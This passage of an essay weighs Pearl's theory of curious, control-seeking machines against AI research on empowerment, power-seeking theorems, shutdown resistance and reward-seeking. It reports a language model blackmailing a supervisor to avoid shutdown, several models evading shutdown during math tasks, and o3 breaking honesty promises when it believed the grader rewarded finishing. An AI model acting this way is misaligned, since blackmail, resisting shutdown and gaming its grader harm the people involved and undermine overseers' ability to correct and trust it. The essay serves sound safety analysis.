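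Ji and colleagues didn't reward the agent for fighting or building. They defined its empowerment only over what it carried, and it fought and built because it would carry nothing if it died. This fits Pearl's idea that a general wish for control can produce behavior that a machine's builders didn't specify. However, the zombies were attacking the agent, and most people don't attack robots.

Another experiment shows how much the builders' choices matter. A simulated four-legged robot shared an arena with a soccer ball. When its empowerment covered all 42 variables, including the angles of its joints, it did not need the ball and went to the middle of the arena, where it had the most room to move. When its empowerment covered only the ball's position, it went to the ball and learned to kick it in different directions. A builder who included people among the things the robot should be able to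 influence would give it a reason to approach them too.

Pearl's view also depends on the machine prevailing over people once it approaches them. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, studied a simple contest between two motorized pendulums joined by an elastic cord. Each was set to maximize its influence over its own angle and to treat the other's movements as noise. When one was much stronger, it tended to swing upright and stay there, restraining the weaker one through the cord. Pendulums of about equal strength could reach the upright position together.

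The stronger pendulum came to dominate the weaker one by pursuing its own freedom of movement in a space they shared, even though domination was not its goal. This supports the view that a large difference in power is dangerous even without malice, and that children learn restraint partly because they keep meeting others as strong as themselves. Pendulums can't bargain, threaten or form alliances, though, so they are a poor guide to how a struggle between machines and people would go.

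Designers can also give a machine the goal of increasing someone else's empowerment. When Shah and colleagues gave one pendulum this goal, a second pendulum reached the upright position in many cases where it was too weak to do so alone. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes a similar goal for AI, and suggests that the resulting agent would accept correction and ask before doing anything irreversible. But the agent might also manipulate people's beliefs, and would sometimes refuse to let people pause it, since people who depend on a machine can lose power when it stops.

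It also matters whom the machine helps. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated assistants that helped one user while a bystander was present. Depending on the assistant's goal and abilities, the bystander lost power in 27% to 96% of the generated environments. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) therefore proposes adding up power fairly across a population. Yang's assistants took power from bystanders without having a goal of gaining it themselves, so a machine doesn't need curiosity to cause this kind of harm.

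### Why most goals favor having options

A machine may also seek control because control helps it achieve its other goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of this. It defines power as an agent's average ability to achieve a range of goals it might have, then examines which actions are best for most of those goals.

Suppose an agent must choose between two corridors. The left one leads to shutdown, and the right one leads to three rooms, any of which the agent can stay in. A goal gives each of the four endings a different score, from 1 to 4, and the agent maximizes its long-run average score. There are 24 ways to assign the scores. Shutdown gets the highest score in 6 of them, so going right is best for the other 18, or 75%. With 999 rooms, going right would be best for 99.9% of the possible assignments.

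The theorems generalize this argument. If one set of possible endings contains a copy of another, the larger set is best at least as often as the smaller one across all the ways of rearranging any goal's scores among the endings. This requires the environment to have certain symmetries, which many environments have if the agent can be shut down. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents that maximize their long-run average score would generally prevent people from deactivating them, if they could.

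Seeking more power isn't always the best way to reach a goal. In one of the paper's examples, the step that leads to more power is the best first step for only a third of randomly drawn goals, because it is a detour for the rest.

A more serious objection is that nobody draws an AI system's goals at random. Developers who train a robot to stop when asked are trying to produce one of the unusual goals for which stopping gets the highest score. In the proof, that goal is one among many, but training may make it much more likely than the others. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that good goals may still be hard to specify. They also acknowledge that their theorems are about agents that always make the best choice, which trained systems rarely do, and that the theorems don't prove superintelligent machines will seek power. The theorems also don't establish when an agent's power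 comes at other people's expense.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, adds that a machine may have several goals at once. Staying switched on might serve one goal and conflict with another, such as respecting what people want. If its actions were about to cause a catastrophe, many of its goals might give it a reason to stop. So anyone predicting such a catastrophe has to show both that survival is useful for most single goals and that the machine doesn't care enough about the things the catastrophe would destroy.

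Thorstad discusses a related theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about a particular agent's preferences. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if nobody presses its off switch will reliably try to prevent anyone from pressing it. One assumption is that the agent doesn't mind tampering with the switch as long as it likes the result. People often do mind such things. For example, a tenant who wants to stay in a flat may still leave when the lease ends because she doesn't want to be someone who breaks her word. Experiments are needed to find out whether developers can train a machine to be like that.

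### Blackmail and shutdown

In *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 test by Anthropic, a language model did something very like the blackmail in Pearl's crib argument. As Thorstad describes it, Claude 4 could infer from a set of fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he canceled the shutdown.

The test supports Pearl's claim that a machine can find out what someone fears and use it. It gives much less support to his explanation of why a machine would do this. Claude 4 learned mainly by predicting text and then from rewards, rather than by exploring as a baby does in its crib. It might have acted to stay switched on so that it could keep doing its job. It might also have been imitating fiction, because the emails contain a threat, a secret and a deadline, which usually lead to blackmail in thrillers.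 The harm to a real supervisor would be the same in either case, but the remedy might be different.

Tests of whether models accept shutdown provide more evidence about motives, because researchers have varied the instructions. According to Thorstad, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of math problems. Partway through, each model was told that asking for the next problem would trigger its shutdown. Three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown and continued the problems between 88% and 95% of the time.

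| Instruction about shutdown | o3 | GPT-5 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply with it | 2% | 0% | 72% |
| Comply even if it interferes with the task | not given | not given | 67% |
| It takes priority over any other instruction | not given | not given | 2% |

The table gives the share of runs in which each model still avoided shutdown, where Thorstad reports it. A plain instruction was almost enough to stop o3 and GPT-5 from doing so. This suggests that they had been putting the task first because nobody had told them whether it mattered more than allowing shutdown. Grok 4's results are harder to explain this way, since it usually kept avoiding shutdown even after the instruction covered exactly this conflict.

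Researchers at Google DeepMind then tried explaining the shutdown more fully. Three leading models stopped resisting altogether when the instructions made clear how to comply. They also stopped when told that the shutdown was meant to wipe them out and replace them with a more capable system. A machine that wanted to keep its control, or just to survive, should have resisted harder then. The result fits much better with the explanation that the models were trying to finish a task and misjudged what people wanted.

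Thorstad thinks the shutdown tests give little reason to expect resistance in a catastrophe, because they used a single harmless task and most of the resistance came from one model. That seems a fair judgment of this evidence. But a machine doesn't need to want control to resist shutdown, as Russell's coffee robot shows, and people won't always think of the right instruction beforehand.

### Learning to please the grader

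Pearl's incurious monkey, which works only for bananas, might still become very interested in whoever hands them out.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether something like this happens to language models. During training, an automated grader scores a model's answers. A model that pursues what its developers intend and one that pursues a high score behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior. To tell them apart, the researchers trained two copies of the same model on invented documents, which taught one copy that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and taught the other the reverse.

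The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 from an early and a late stage of a training run that included no safety training. They set what each copy of the model believed about the grader, which is an intervention in Pearl's sense. They then gave each copy a programming task that it could complete only by breaking a promise of honesty to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
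|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version often stated its choice explicitly in its written reasoning. Each percentage comes from about 300 attempts, so a difference of 78 points is too large to be due to chance. In a separate experiment, training another OpenAI model to cheat on tests raised the average effect of such beliefs from 33 to 86 points.

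The results are strong evidence that training by reward can produce a motive nobody intended, as Hinton fears. The late version of the model didn't try to control the grader, and it was quite honest when it thought honesty would be rewarded. But Højmark and colleagues think that, in the extreme, such a model might try to take over the process that rewards it. Its reason for controlling people would then be reward, not the curiosity Pearl has in mind.

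Pearl said a robot must be curious to be general, so he might say these models aren't the machines he means. That would protect his theory, but the best evidence for dangerous behavior in machines would then come from machines it doesn't cover. So far, the experiments give much stronger support to his conclusion, that machines may act against the people who built them, than to his explanation of why.

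### Whether better training would help

Better instructions worked in most of the shutdown tests, but a model that doesn't get them may behave as before. Training might bring a more lasting improvement. After training on the invented documents about the grader, both copies of the early o3 broke their promise less often than the original model, even the copy that believed the grader rewards finishing. Højmark and colleagues suspect this happened because the documents discussed honesty so much. The late version was less affected, and its copy that believed the grader rewards finishing broke the promise about as often as before.

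The usual remedy for bad behavior is to train against it, in a wider range of situations if necessary. Højmark and colleagues warn that if a model is motivated to please its grader, this training may teach it only what gets rewarded in those situations, without changing its motives. If the model always correctly predicts what the grader wants, it gets full marks and the training has nothing to correct.

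They cite preliminary support for this from a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues. In that study, training meant to improve a model's conduct carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders. This gives some support to Pearl's doubt that programmed responsibility would hold, though for a reason he didn't give.

Good test results give only limited reassurance for the same reason, since a model whose goal is to please its grader will do well on any test where it can infer what the grader wants. Tests can also miss rare misbehavior. If a model misbehaved once in every 1,000 dilemmas, a test of 300 dilemmas would find no misbehavior about 74% of the time.

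Pearl's robot would be harder to teach than these models in one respect. Developers can try to remove a model's tendency to please its grader altogether, because they have no reason to keep it. The builders in the crib scenario would be rewarding the robot for gaining control over its surroundings while teaching it to leave people in control of themselves. They might do both by rewarding only control over objects, as Ji and colleagues did with the ball. But a robot that learned to move the ball by getting someone to kick it would earn the same reward.
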